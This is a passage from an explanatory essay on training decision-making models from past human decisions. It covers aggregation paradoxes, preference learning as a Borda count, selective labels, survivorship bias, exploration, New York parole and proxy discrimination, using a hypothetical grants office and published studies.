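Leaving the officers' names out of the model, as synthetic crowdsourcing requires, does not solve this. The model averages over decisions, so an officer who has made three times as many decisions has three times as much influence. In the court Laqueur and Copus imagine, all the judges vote on every case. To get closer to that, engineers could include the officer's name in training, predict what each officer would do with a new application, and give those predictions equal weight. For the ramps, this gives 50% regardless of the rota,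 which correctly reflects the split between the two officers. This works only if each officer has decided enough applications of each kind. If A has handled every ramp application, the record contains nothing about B's view of them.

### Majorities on the reasons and on the decision

Equal votes would not remove every difficulty. Suppose the written policy allows payment for a ramp only if the ramp is essential for the owner and the builder's estimate is fair. Three officers read the same file.

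| | Is the ramp essential? | Is the estimate fair? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer 1 | Yes | Yes | Grant |
| Officer 2 | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Officer 3 | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

Each officer has applied the policy correctly, yet the majority views on the two conditions imply a grant while the majority decision is a refusal. This is called the discursive dilemma. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no method of combining such judgments can treat all deciders alike and all questions alike and always give consistent answers.

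For an office with many such cases on record, the choice of label determines the result. If the three officers handle equal shares of the ramp applications and always judge them as in the table, a model trained on their decisions will predict a one-third chance of a grant, and software using it will refuse the ramp. Engineers could instead train one model on the officers' findings about need and another on their findings about price. Each would predict a two-thirds chance of "yes". If the software treats both conditions as met and then applies the written policy, it will grant the ramp.

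Smaller choices also matter. If the engineers multiply the two chances instead of settling each question first, they get 4/9, or 44%, and the software refuses. If a language model learns the findings and the decisions side by side, it could draft a letter telling the owner that the ramp is essential and the price is fair, but the city won't pay.

If the software learns from findings, the council can correct them one at a time. It could declare all wheelchair ramps essential, for instance, without changing how the software judges estimates. But the software will sometimes approve applications that most officers would refuse. The findings are also often missing or unreliable, because an officer who refuses an application tends to write down only one sufficient reason. Officer 2 would then record only the unfair price, and Officer 3 only that the ramp was inessential. If the grant counts as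 a "yes" on both conditions, each condition would have one "yes" and one "no" on record, and both majorities would disappear. To train the software on findings, the office would need a form on which officers record a finding on every condition for every application, preferably before they decide.

### What pooled comparisons add up to

Pooling has similar effects when officers rank applications. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) examine "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's comparisons but is not an input to the model, such as who is comparing or which criterion they have in mind. They prove that when there is hidden context, preference learning with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the others. The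 proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options is equally common.

The Borda count can choose a different option from the one a majority ranks first. Suppose three of five officers rank a roof first, a ramp second and a boiler third, while the other two rank the ramp first, the boiler second and the roof third. The ramp wins the Borda count.

| | Preferred to the roof | Preferred to the ramp | Preferred to the boiler | Average |
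|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Ramp | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Boiler | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most officers prefer the roof to either alternative, but the ramp has the highest average, so the model ranks the ramp first. The fitted scores give the ramp a 58% chance of being preferred to the roof, although only 40% of the officers prefer it. The model places all three repairs on a single scale, which can't represent both of the officers' orderings.

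Without the boiler, the roof would beat the ramp by 60% to 40%. The officers' views on boilers therefore change how the model ranks roofs against ramps. As with the rota, the ranking also depends on which data the office happens to collect. If it collects many more comparisons between roofs and ramps than between other repairs, the roof can rank first again.

Some people would defend the ramp as the better choice, since nobody ranked it last and two officers ranked the roof last. The Borda count is a respectable rule with a long history. But an office that trains a preference model adopts this rule without considering others, and it may not do what the council would want for people with unusual needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a federal grant for poorer students, so it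 learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but may leave poorer students unaware of how they could afford college.

More comparisons would not fix this, because they show which option people prefer but not how strongly. Suppose half the officers in one office think a ramp is worth 3 points more than a boiler and half think it is worth 1 point less. On average, the ramp is ahead by 1. In another office, half think the ramp is worth 1 point more and half think it is worth 3 points less, so the boiler is ahead by 1. Both offices will produce comparisons that split 50–50. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no method relying on comparisons alone can always put the options in order of average value. They also prove that, under mild conditions, preference learning does recover that order if the hidden context only adds the same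 kind of random variation to every option. So pooling decisions can work when officers are erratic, but not in general when they have different priorities.

Under the Borda count, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three officers who favour the roof learn that their rankings will train the software, they could pretend to rank the ramp last. The ramp's average would fall to 40%, the boiler's would rise to 50%, and the roof would win with 60%. Rankings that officers made before anyone planned to train a model are less likely to be distorted this way.

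As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train models to predict a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that hidden context affects that option. They also calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the options, with hidden context accounting for the rest. They tested this on chatbot responses that people had compared for either helpfulness or harmlessness. The share from differences between options was 0.89 and 0.77 for the two sets of comparisons separately, but 0.53 when the researchers mixed them without labeling which criterion applied to each comparison. A grants office could use the method to find the kinds of repair that divide its officers, though it wouldn't learn which officers were right. If the record names the officers, comparing their rankings directly would be simpler.

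### Learning only where the deciders agree

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose learning from past decisions only where experts agree, and from later outcomes everywhere else. Their main example is a child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The county already uses a model that predicts whether an investigation will end with the child's removal from home. But call workers also want to find children who are at risk but don't need to be removed, and the workers' past decisions may contain knowledge that removal outcomes don't capture.

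Usually only one worker has decided each case, so nobody can observe agreement directly. The method infers it and then changes the labels:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions, and pick out the cases where it gives one decision a probability of at least, say, 95%.
2. Check that this confidence doesn't come from one or two people who happen to handle all the cases of that kind. To do this, estimate how each prediction would shift if a particular expert's past decisions counted slightly more. Keep the case if no expert could shift the prediction noticeably, or if the influence is spread over many experts and nearly all of it supports the predicted decision.
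3. For the cases that remain, use the expert's decision as the label. For all others, use the observed outcome. Train the final model on this mixture.

The second step deals with part of the rota problem. A kind of case that only Officer A has handled should fail the check, however predictable A is. The ramps that A and B dispute would fail at the first step, because a pooled rate of 65% or 35% is far from the threshold.

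De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on real emergency-department records with 20 simulated experts. The observed outcome was whether the patient was admitted to hospital. The simulation also counted patients as needing priority if they were over 65 or in severe pain, which the outcome label missed but the experts knew. The study measured the chance that a model scores a random patient who needs priority above one who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. A model trained only on outcomes scored about 0.80, and one trained only on decisions scored between 0.43 and 0.55, depending on the experts' errors. A model trained on the mixed labels scored 0.86 in every version of the simulation. The experts' decisions therefore helped even when a model trained only on them did about as well as guessing, or worse.

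This gain was so large partly because the simulation was designed so that the experts were highly accurate on exactly the patients the outcome label missed and made most of their mistakes on other patients. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that, on the real hotline records, the method made the model more precise on cases where workers had recognised a risk that the removal label did not capture.

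The method assumes that experts who agree are right. Further simulations tested this by making the experts wrongly turn away women.

| Simulated bias | Outcomes only | Decisions only | Mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All experts turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and turns them all away | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.801 |
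| All experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

In the first three rows, the mixed labels did no worse than the outcomes alone, because the biased decisions were either too inconsistent to pass the threshold or came too heavily from one person. In the last row, all the experts shared the bias, so the method treated it as expertise and did far worse than ignoring the experts would have.

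De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how often the model selects each group before and after adding the experts' decisions. The gap between men and women shifted by 0.10 to 0.21 in the first three simulations and by 0.59 in the last. A large shift is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove bias, since the experts might be correcting an unfair outcome label. De-Arteaga and colleagues say people who know the field have to judge whether agreement among its experts is likely to reflect knowledge.

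In the simplified grants record, the officers agree on at most 88% of applications of any kind, so a 95% threshold would leave nothing to learn from their decisions. A fuller record might contain narrower groups on which they nearly always agree, such as elderly owners with low incomes, leaking roofs and no arrears. For the ramps, the software would have to rely on later outcomes. An inspector can report whether a ramp is still in use a year later, but not whether the city should have paid for it, so the council would have to decide that.

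## Cases and outcomes missing from the record

De-Arteaga and colleagues' method requires later outcomes for cases on which decision-makers disagree, but the hypothetical grants office has no outcomes for the applications it refused. Other cases are missing from the record entirely because people withdrew or never applied, or because the office threw the file away. Treating the surviving cases as typical of all cases is survivorship bias.

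### How cases disappear

Suppose 300 owners in the city have leaking roofs and incomes slightly over the limit. Most hear about the limit and give up. Only 20 apply, either because their ceilings are about to come down or because a friend told them that officers bend the rule. The officers give 15 of them half grants, so a model trained on the record learns that three-quarters of applicants just over the limit should get help. If the council then advertises the scheme and the other 280 owners apply, the model will approve grants for many small leaks, unless the files describe leaks well enough for it to distinguish small leaks from serious ones.

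Records can also omit applicants who withdrew. Suppose 100 people apply for a wheelchair ramp, and an officer rings 30 of them to say they have no chance. They withdraw, and the office deletes their applications. The officers approve 50 of the remaining 70, so the grant rate in the record is 71%, although only half the people who applied got a ramp. A model that imitates this record will approve a larger share of applicants than the officers did, because the record leaves out the refusals they made by phone.

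Settlements leave a similar gap in arbitration records. The AAA's AI arbitrator learned from awards, and a settled dispute usually produces no reasoned award. Parties settle more easily when they expect the same result, so close cases probably make up a larger share of awards than of all disputes. Contractors could therefore win half of the awards even if more or less than half of all contractors with a dispute are in the right.

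Offices also destroy old files, and they rarely choose them at random. Suppose the office received 100 applications a year for 15 years and granted half of them, but kept the grants for the auditors and shredded refusals after seven years. Its files would now contain 750 grants and 350 refusals, an apparent grant rate of 68%, with no refusals from the first eight years. Engineers who know about the shredding can leave out those years, but they can't correct for the officer's phone calls, which left no trace.

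Sealing also removes outcomes from the record. *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022) uses arrest data from New York State that cover only unsealed arrests. In those data, someone whose only arrest is sealed looks the same as someone who was never arrested.

### Selective labels

Even a record of every application can lack outcomes for the ones refused. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the office, the officers approve 400, and a year later 320 of those 400 repairs (80%) are still sound. If the officers had approved everyone, the success rate could have been anywhere from 32%, if all 600 refused repairs had failed, to 92%, if all 600 had lasted. The record is compatible with any figure in this range. The range is 60 percentage points wide because the officers refused 60% of applicants, so adding more applications approved at the same rate would not narrow it.

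*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, gave this problem its name. Medicine has an older version, "verification bias", which arises when researchers judge a diagnostic test only on the patients whom doctors selected for a second, definitive test. Begg and Greenes wrote about it in 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026).

The problem affects lenient software more than strict software. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working as a student for a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether a model could do better than its loan officers. If the model would have refused a loan that an officer had made, D'Amour could look up whether the borrower repaid, but there were no repayment records for loans that the model would have made and an officer had refused.

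Suppose software for the grants office would also approve 400 of the 1,000 applications. The officers approved 300 of these, and 260 of the 300 repairs lasted. They refused the other 100, so no one knows whether those repairs would have lasted. The software's success rate is therefore between 65% (260 of 400) and 90% (360 of 400). The officers' rate was 80%, so the office can't tell whether the software or the officers did better.

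D'Amour gives a general formula for the uncertainty when the comparison also counts mistaken refusals. It is

(1 + *c*) × Pr(officer refuses, software approves),

where *c* is the cost of refusing a repair that would have lasted, relative to the cost of paying for one that fails. In the example, the disputed applications are 10% of the total. If the two mistakes are equally bad, *c* is 1 and the range is 20 percentage points wide. Either the software made 100 mistakes that the officers avoided, or the officers made 100 that the software would have avoided, or the truth is somewhere between. Only the disputed applications matter here, so software that seldom approves what officers refuse is fairly easy to evaluate.

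### Filling the gaps from similar cases

The usual correction is to find approved applications similar to the refused ones and assume the refused ones would have turned out the same way. Lenders call this reject inference. They fit a model of repayment to the people who got loans, use it to estimate how the refused applicants would have done, and add those estimates to the data. Another version, inverse probability weighting, counts some approved cases more than once. If officers approve one in ten applications of a certain kind, each approved one counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for the applications they refused.

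Both versions assume that officers chose between similar files only for reasons recorded in them. Suppose 100 applications look identical on paper. The officers know that 50 of the builders are careful and 50 are careless, but the form has no place to record this. They approve the 50 applications with careful builders, and 90% of those repairs last. Reject inference then gives the other 50 repairs a 90% chance too, although only 40% would have lasted. The true rate for all 100 is 65%. A record ten times as long would make the estimate more precise but leave it just as wrong.

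Magistrates in Harris County sometimes relied on such unrecorded facts. Laqueur and Copus point out that the resulting error can go in either direction. Suppose officers turn down owners who complain a lot, and these are the owners who make a builder come back and finish the job. The refused repairs would then have lasted longer than similar approved ones, and reject inference would underestimate how long they would have lasted.

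*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard methods often can't cope with selective labels even when the files contain everything. If every officer refuses every ramp for a rented house, the record has no approved ramp of that kind for a correction to copy or count ten times. If officers approve very few, correction is possible but unreliable, because one collapsed ramp could be counted as a hundred.

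In some institutions the assumption is more believable. At the company studied in *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025), recruiters choose whom to interview from online applications, without meeting or speaking to applicants, so they know little that isn't in the data. When nobody can vouch for the assumption, an analyst can examine how wrong the answer might be. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) derives limits on the bias that unrecorded factors could cause. The analyst still needs a judgment of how strong those factors could plausibly be, which for the careless builders would have to come from the officers.

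### Comparing lenient and strict deciders

Lakkaraju and colleagues' own remedy, contraction, doesn't fill in any outcomes. It uses the fact that some deciders approve more cases than others. Suppose a clerk assigns applications by lot, and two officers get 100 each. Officer 1 approves 80, and 20 of those repairs fail. Officer 2 approves 60, and 13 fail. To compare the software with Officer 2:

1. Take the 80 repairs that Officer 1 approved, all of which have known outcomes.
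2. Have the software rank them by predicted risk of failure.
3. Remove the 20 with the highest predicted risk, so that 60 remain, as many as Officer 2 approved.
4. Count the failures among the 60.

If 8 of the 60 failed, the software would have approved as many repairs as Officer 2 with 5 fewer failures. The comparison is fair even if Officer 2 knew things that aren't in the file, because it uses only real outcomes and the lottery gave both officers the same mix of applicants.

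The comparison includes Officer 1's own judgment, since the software chose only among repairs that Officer 1 had already approved. If Officer 1 is especially good at spotting hopeless cases, the software gets some of the credit. The method also can't test predictions about cases that even the most lenient decider rejects. In Laqueur and Copus's example, the most lenient member of a parole board releases 40% of prisoners, so the accuracy of the predictions is untested for the other 60%.

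*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to New York bail decisions. Stricter judges jailed a larger share of defendants than the most lenient fifth of judges did (by 13.0 percentage points), which cut missed court dates by 18.7%. The same increase in jailing would have cut missed court dates by 32.9% if the additional people jailed had been those with the highest predicted risk. In this calculation, the additional people are all chosen from those the lenient judges released, so their behaviour after release is on record. Kleinberg and colleagues also report evidence that the lenient judges weren't unusually good at screening out bad risks.

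Kleinberg and colleagues' best-known estimate is less secure. They calculate that if the algorithm had made all the decisions, New York could have had about 25% fewer missed court dates with the same number of people in jail, or about 42% fewer people in jail with no more missed dates. Because the algorithm would release some people whom the judges jailed, the estimate depends on a guess about what those people would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues based that guess on similar defendants who were released, which amounts to reject inference. They found similar results when they made fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges knew.

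An institution can learn more by running a trial, as Ben-Michael and colleagues propose in the work that D'Amour's article discusses. Suppose a clerk randomly assigns 1,000 applications to officers who work alone and 1,000 to officers who see the software's advice. The first group approves 400, of which 320 last and 80 fail. The second approves 450, of which 365 last and 85 fail. Nobody knows how many good repairs either group refused. But because the assignment was random, about the same number in each group would have lasted if the office had paid for them all. The second group's 45 additional lasting repairs therefore mean that the advice prevented 45 mistaken refusals, but it also led to 5 more failures, apart from chance differences between the groups.

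That trial compares officers with and without advice. Its results can narrow the range of possible success rates for software deciding alone, especially if the two groups of officers approve different applications, but they can't give an exact rate. Suppose the software would approve 500 of every 1,000 applications. Of those 500, a strict group of officers approved 350, of which 330 lasted, and a lenient group approved 400, of which 310 lasted and 90 failed. At least 330 of the 500 would therefore last and at least 90 would fail, so the software's success rate is between 66% and 82%. The lenient group's results alone would give a range of 62% to 82%. D'Amour notes that using both groups improves on the earlier approach of comparing an algorithm only with the most lenient system.

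### Conclusions that hold whatever the missing outcomes are

Sometimes a range is enough to settle a decision. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask when an existing rule is certainly worse than some alternative, however much unrecorded information the deciders used. They fill in each missing outcome with whatever value would make the existing rule correct. If another rule still does better, it would do better whatever the missing outcomes really were.

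Suppose the office has software that refuses to pay for any boiler over $5,000. Officers overruled it in 70 of 100 such cases, and 60 of those 70 boilers were still working a year later. The test assumes that the 30 boilers the office didn't pay for would all have failed, which gives 60 successes and 40 failures. Approving these boilers would therefore be right more often than refusing them, whatever would have happened to those 30. If the officers had approved only 40, of which 35 worked, the test would count 35 successes and 65 failures. The software's rule might then be right, and the office would have to find out more.

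Liu and colleagues do this for two groups of people. They look for an alternative rule that is more accurate for both groups without widening the gap between their approval rates. If the existing rule fails the test, they show how to construct a single alternative that is better whatever the missing outcomes were. The result covers yes-or-no outcomes and requires the record to contain both successes and failures for every kind of case, so it would not help with the ramps for rented houses.

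If outcomes are missing only for reasons recorded in the file, and every kind of case has a reasonable chance of approval, Liu and colleagues can estimate the whole trade-off between accuracy and equality instead of only bounding it. They are still preparing the software and the first applications to real data.

An institution can also collect some of the missing outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates the range of possible losses in the worst cases and ranks missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to the cost of collecting it. The grants office might inspect houses whose owners were refused a grant but found the money elsewhere. This would show how well some of the refused repairs lasted, though owners who could raise $9,000 on their own may also have hired better builders.

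### Estimated labels

Some institutions treat a missing outcome as a bad or negative one without noticing. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, describe hospital datasets in which patients who never had a test count as healthy. Doctors test women less often for heart disease, so a model trained on such data may learn that women are less often ill and recommend even fewer tests for them. Their method replaces the assumed negatives with pseudo-labels, which are estimated chances of illness:

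1. Train a model of illness on tested patients only.
2. Train a second model to predict which patients doctors test, using the patient's group as well as the medical facts.
3. Give each untested patient the first model's estimate as a label.
4. Retrain the illness model on the real and estimated labels together. This step lowers the estimates for untested patients, most of all for the kinds of patient that doctors usually test, which leaves neglected patients relatively higher.
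5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

In simulations and on hospital data about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, this method reduced the difference in performance between groups without making the model worse at ranking patients by risk. It assumes that the recorded facts are enough to predict illness, and that a patient's group affects testing but has no further effect on illness once those facts are known. The first assumption fails if a doctor orders tests for people who look grey but nobody records how they look. Chang and Wiens show that where doctors never test a certain kind of patient, the retraining step leaves the original estimate unchanged, because there are no test results to learn from.

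Experts can supply the guesses instead. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns patients in hospital after a cardiac arrest. For some of them, nobody can ever observe whether they would have recovered. The researchers score the model against actual outcomes where these are known, and against clinicians' opinions about what would have happened to the other patients. They call these opinions imperfect but clinically meaningful. The method takes up clinicians' time, and if the clinicians are too pessimistic about some kind of patient, a model with the same fault will score well.

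### Approving some cases in order to learn

An institution that controls its decisions can observe the missing outcomes by approving some cases it would normally refuse. Suppose a new roof coating is worth paying for only if more than 80% of such coatings last, and the officers think the true share is equally likely to be 60% or 95%. The average is 77.5%, so an officer who considers only the application on her desk will refuse it. Later officers will refuse for the same reason, so the office will never learn which share is correct.

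Suppose instead that it pays for 50 coatings as a trial. The expected loss is 50 × (0.80 − 0.775), or 1.25 successful repairs. Fifty coatings are easily enough to tell a 60% success rate from a 95% one. If the rate is 95%, each later coating adds an average of 0.15 successful repairs, so with 1,000 later applications the expected gain from the trial is 0.5 × 1,000 × 0.15, or 75 successful repairs.

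*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) derives the best policy for a simple version of this problem, in which all applicants look alike and later rewards count somewhat less than earlier ones. The office should start with a lower standard than it would apply if it knew the success rate, and become stricter as outcomes accumulate. If the results are bad enough, it should stop approving altogether, although an unlucky run may have misled it and it won't find out. Wei also shows that if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the office should never stop completely.

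Wei also cites a finding by Kilbertus and colleagues that if an office always refuses everyone below a fixed score, later models trained on its record may never discover the best policy. An office can discover it by giving everyone at least some chance of approval. In a later thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), Kilbertus therefore suggests training systems to make good decisions directly, instead of training them to predict outcomes and deciding afterwards.

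Li and colleagues tested exploration on 88,666 applications submitted to a large American company from January 2016 to April 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their written applications, and about one interview in ten led to a hire. A standard model chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. An exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty, so if two applicants had the same predicted chance, it ranked the one with the less certain prediction higher.

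| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. Because the company had hired few of them before, the standard model selected few for interviews. The exploring model selected more of them for the same reason, although it was not designed to increase diversity. It led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard model, but both models did far better than the recruiters.

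The hire rates for the two models are estimates, since the company interviewed only the people its recruiters chose. Li and colleagues therefore checked them in three ways, each with its own weakness:

- Among people who did get interviews, those with high scores from either model were much more likely to get the job. This leaves out everyone the recruiters rejected, who may have been worse.
- Inverse probability weighting, which produced the hire rates in the table, assumes that recruiters used nothing beyond the recorded facts.
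- The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. If recruiters had useful unrecorded knowledge, the people chosen by strict ones should have done better at interview. They did not. This comparison also showed that interviewing more of the borderline applicants whom the exploring model rated highly would raise the hire rate, but it covers only borderline applicants.

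Nobody used the exploring model to choose real interviewees. It was run on old applications and could learn only from people whom recruiters had in fact interviewed, so it had no outcomes for the other applicants. Its measure of quality was whether the company made an offer and the applicant accepted. If the final interviewers had poor judgment, the model learned to favor the applicants they tended to choose. Among the few hired people with later records, higher scores did appear to go with better performance ratings and more promotions.

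Exploration does little harm in this setting, because a wasted interview takes only a few hours of staff time. In bail decisions, the equivalent is releasing someone who looks dangerous to see what happens. In the grants office, each trial coating uses money that could have paid for a roof repair with better odds of success. The council should probably decide in advance how much of the budget may go to exploration.

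### Parole in New York

Laqueur and Copus combined several partial checks to study parole, where outcomes are mostly missing. New York's parole board decides whether people who have served their minimum sentence may leave prison. Between 2012 and 2015, it released just under 20% of those it considered. Laqueur and Copus trained a model on 4,168 men released in those years, using 91 facts about each, such as age, sentence and earlier arrests. The model predicted whether a man would be arrested within three years, either for any offense or for a violent felony. They then applied it to the men the board had refused. The two groups had similar predicted risks, so the board seemed to be keeping many low-risk men in prison and releasing many high-risk ones.

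The board might have known something that the data didn't record. Laqueur and Copus couldn't use the contraction method, because their data didn't identify the board members in each case. Instead, they looked for men the board had refused whose later history they could observe.

| People checked | What the model predicted | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,642 refused at one hearing and heard again by the end of 2015 | Release | 20% | 24% |
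| 6,784 refused, then freed when their sentences ended | Violent felony arrest within three years | 9% | 11.7% |
| 1,998 released in 2017, when the board had become more lenient | Any arrest within one year | 15% | 17.6% |
| The same 1,998 | Violent felony arrest within one year | 3% | 3% |

The repeat hearings provide a check for strong unrecorded reasons to refuse release. If the board had such reasons at the first hearing, many would still have applied at the second, and the board would have released fewer men than predicted, but it released slightly more. This check is weak by itself, because two years usually passed between hearings and the men may have changed.

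The men freed at the end of their sentences were arrested about as often as predicted overall, but 30% more often than predicted for violent crimes. Because the board's release rate had risen to 31%, the 2017 group includes men it would probably have refused in earlier years. These additional men were about 35% of the group. If they account for the whole difference between 15% and 17.6%, their true arrest rate was about 50% higher than predicted.

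So the model underestimated the risk of refused men, by perhaps a third to a half. Laqueur and Copus allowed for at least twice that error by assuming that the true risk was double the prediction. They estimate that even then, the board could have released 49% of the people it considered, instead of 20%, without raising the arrest rate among those released. If the predictions were correct, it could have released 80%. If the board had instead released the same number of people but chosen those with lower risk, the share arrested within three years would have fallen from 33% to 17% if the true risk was double the prediction, or to 10% if the predictions were correct.

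The estimate of 49% holds the arrest rate constant, so the additional people released would have been no more dangerous on average than those the board already chose to release. The number of arrests would still rise. At a rate of 33%, releasing 20 of every 100 people leads to about 7 being arrested, and releasing 49 could lead to about 16.

The checks also have survivorship problems. A sentence of fifteen years to life has no end date, so men serving one can't appear among the 6,784. These are often men convicted of murder, whose release the board would most fear. But the evidence about such men is reassuring. Only about 1% of those the board released after a conviction for second-degree murder were later arrested for a violent felony, compared with almost 12% of those convicted of third-degree burglary.

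Laqueur and Copus suspect that the board was punishing the original crime or protecting itself from public anger. In 2011 the legislature had told it to focus on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending, though the law still lets it consider other things. Someone who thinks a murderer should serve longer regardless of risk will not count every one of these refusals as a mistake, but can learn from the study how many low-risk men the policy keeps in prison.

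### Predicting decisions instead of outcomes

Training software to predict decisions instead of outcomes fills only some of the gaps in the record. Every refused application has a decision, so the 600 refusals are as informative as the 400 grants, which is a real advantage if the aim is to forecast what officers will do. But there is no decision for the 280 owners who never applied, the 30 who withdrew after a phone call, or the parties who settled. The software will therefore have to handle such people's cases without having been trained on any, and once it is in use, its own refusals will shape the record.

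Training a model only to predict decisions also leaves out their outcomes, which are the only evidence of whether the decisions were good. Li and colleagues trained a third model to predict whom the recruiters would choose to interview. Among people who were interviewed, this model's scores had only a very weak, negative correlation with being hired, so a company that copied its recruiters perfectly would have copied a selection method that hardly worked.

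Kleinberg and colleagues found the opposite with bail. They trained a model to predict whether judges would release each defendant, then simulated releasing defendants in the order of those predictions. The model did much better than the judges, as Dawes's models of professors had. In both studies, the researchers needed outcomes to learn whether the model did better than the people it copied. The AAA has no outcome data for its awards, so it can't tell whether its AI arbitrator is more like the model of the judges or the model of the recruiters.

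Even when a good outcome is recorded, the decision may not have caused it. An inspector who finds a sound roof a year after a grant knows the repair lasted, but the owner might have paid for it anyway. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe systems that predict well but fail to improve the lives of the people concerned, and they argue for measuring what a system changes. To do that, the grants office would have to compare similar owners with and without grants, including some of those it refused.

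The office could easily close some of these gaps from now on by logging every enquiry, keeping withdrawn applications with the reason for withdrawal, and shredding grants and refusals on the same schedule. It could also phone a random sample of refused applicants a year later and ask what happened to the roof. None of this would recover the past fifteen years, but whoever trains the next model would have some idea who was missing from the records.

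## How past discrimination passes into a model

A record with no missing cases or outcomes can still teach a model to discriminate, if the deciders did. St George's Hospital Medical School in London provided an early example. The *British Medical Journal* told the story in a 1988 editorial, *A Blot on the Profession*. (The AI Incident Database, which reprints it, gives the year as 1998.)

Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of its admissions assessors, wrote a computer program to do the first sorting of applications. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports that the assessors rejected three-quarters of applicants at this stage, based on their paper applications, and that about 70% of those interviewed got an offer. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose, turned their habits into rules, and adjusted the rules until, by 1979, the program's results correlated 90–95%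 with the panel's gradings. He wanted to save work and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors. By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial selection.

The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum, an applicant with a non-European name could lose 15 points, and women lost three on average. In December 1986 two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of the roughly 2,000 applicants a year (2,500 according to IEEE Spectrum) may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or origin. The school later offered places to three people it had turned down.

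The program succeeded by the school's own test, which was agreement with the panel. It was, in the editorial's words, "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". It discriminated because it copied the panel's decisions closely. If the panel would have refused the same 60 people and interviewed 60 others instead, a program without the penalties would have disagreed with the panel on 120 more applications, or 6 in every 100, and the school would have judged it worse. Adding decisions from more assessors would not have helped if they all shared the bias.

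St George's admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most London medical schools; about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. But its prejudice was written in code, where investigators could find it. An internal review had already noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, and Franglen had replied that they came from earlier admissions data and made little difference. The commission criticised the staff because many did not know what the program contained. A model trained on a record today would be harder to investigate, because it would consist of thousands or billions of numbers, with no line that takes off 15 points.

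### Why deleting the group column fails

Franglen's program was designed to infer race. A model can do something similar without anyone intending it by using a proxy, a field that predicts group membership and so can stand in for it.

Suppose the invented grants office has granted 80% of applications from group A and 60% of equally good applications from group B. It deletes the group column before training a model, but keeps the applicant's district. The North and the South each have 1,000 applicants. Those in the North are 90% group A, and those in the South are 90% group B. The model learns the average rate in each district:

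North: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%

South: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 60% = 62%

So 16 of the 20 percentage points remain as a difference between districts. Members of group A in the South now share the penalty, and the few members of group B in the North mostly escape it. The average prediction is 76.4% for group A and 63.6% for group B.

The software's decisions can be more unequal than its predictions. If the budget covers half the applications and the software funds those with the highest predictions, it will fund everyone in the North and nobody in the South. It will therefore fund 90% of group A and 10% of group B, a much wider gap than the officers produced.

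Reuters reported in 2018 that a team at Amazon had started building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained it on CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the team had realised that the software marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made it neutral to those terms, but they couldn't be sure it would not penalise others. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

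The grants office could also delete the district, but surnames, builders and house types might together still identify the group. Each deletion also removes useful information. Houses in the South may be older and need more work, and a model without the district may fail to account for this.

Keeping the group column during training can work better. The model then learns that the office granted 80% to group A and 60% to group B in both districts, so giving weight to the district would not improve its predictions. Engineers can then set the model to treat every new applicant as a member of group A, which gives 80% everywhere. However, this assumes that the whole 20-point difference was discrimination, and the law may forbid using the group at all.

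### Two explanations for the same record

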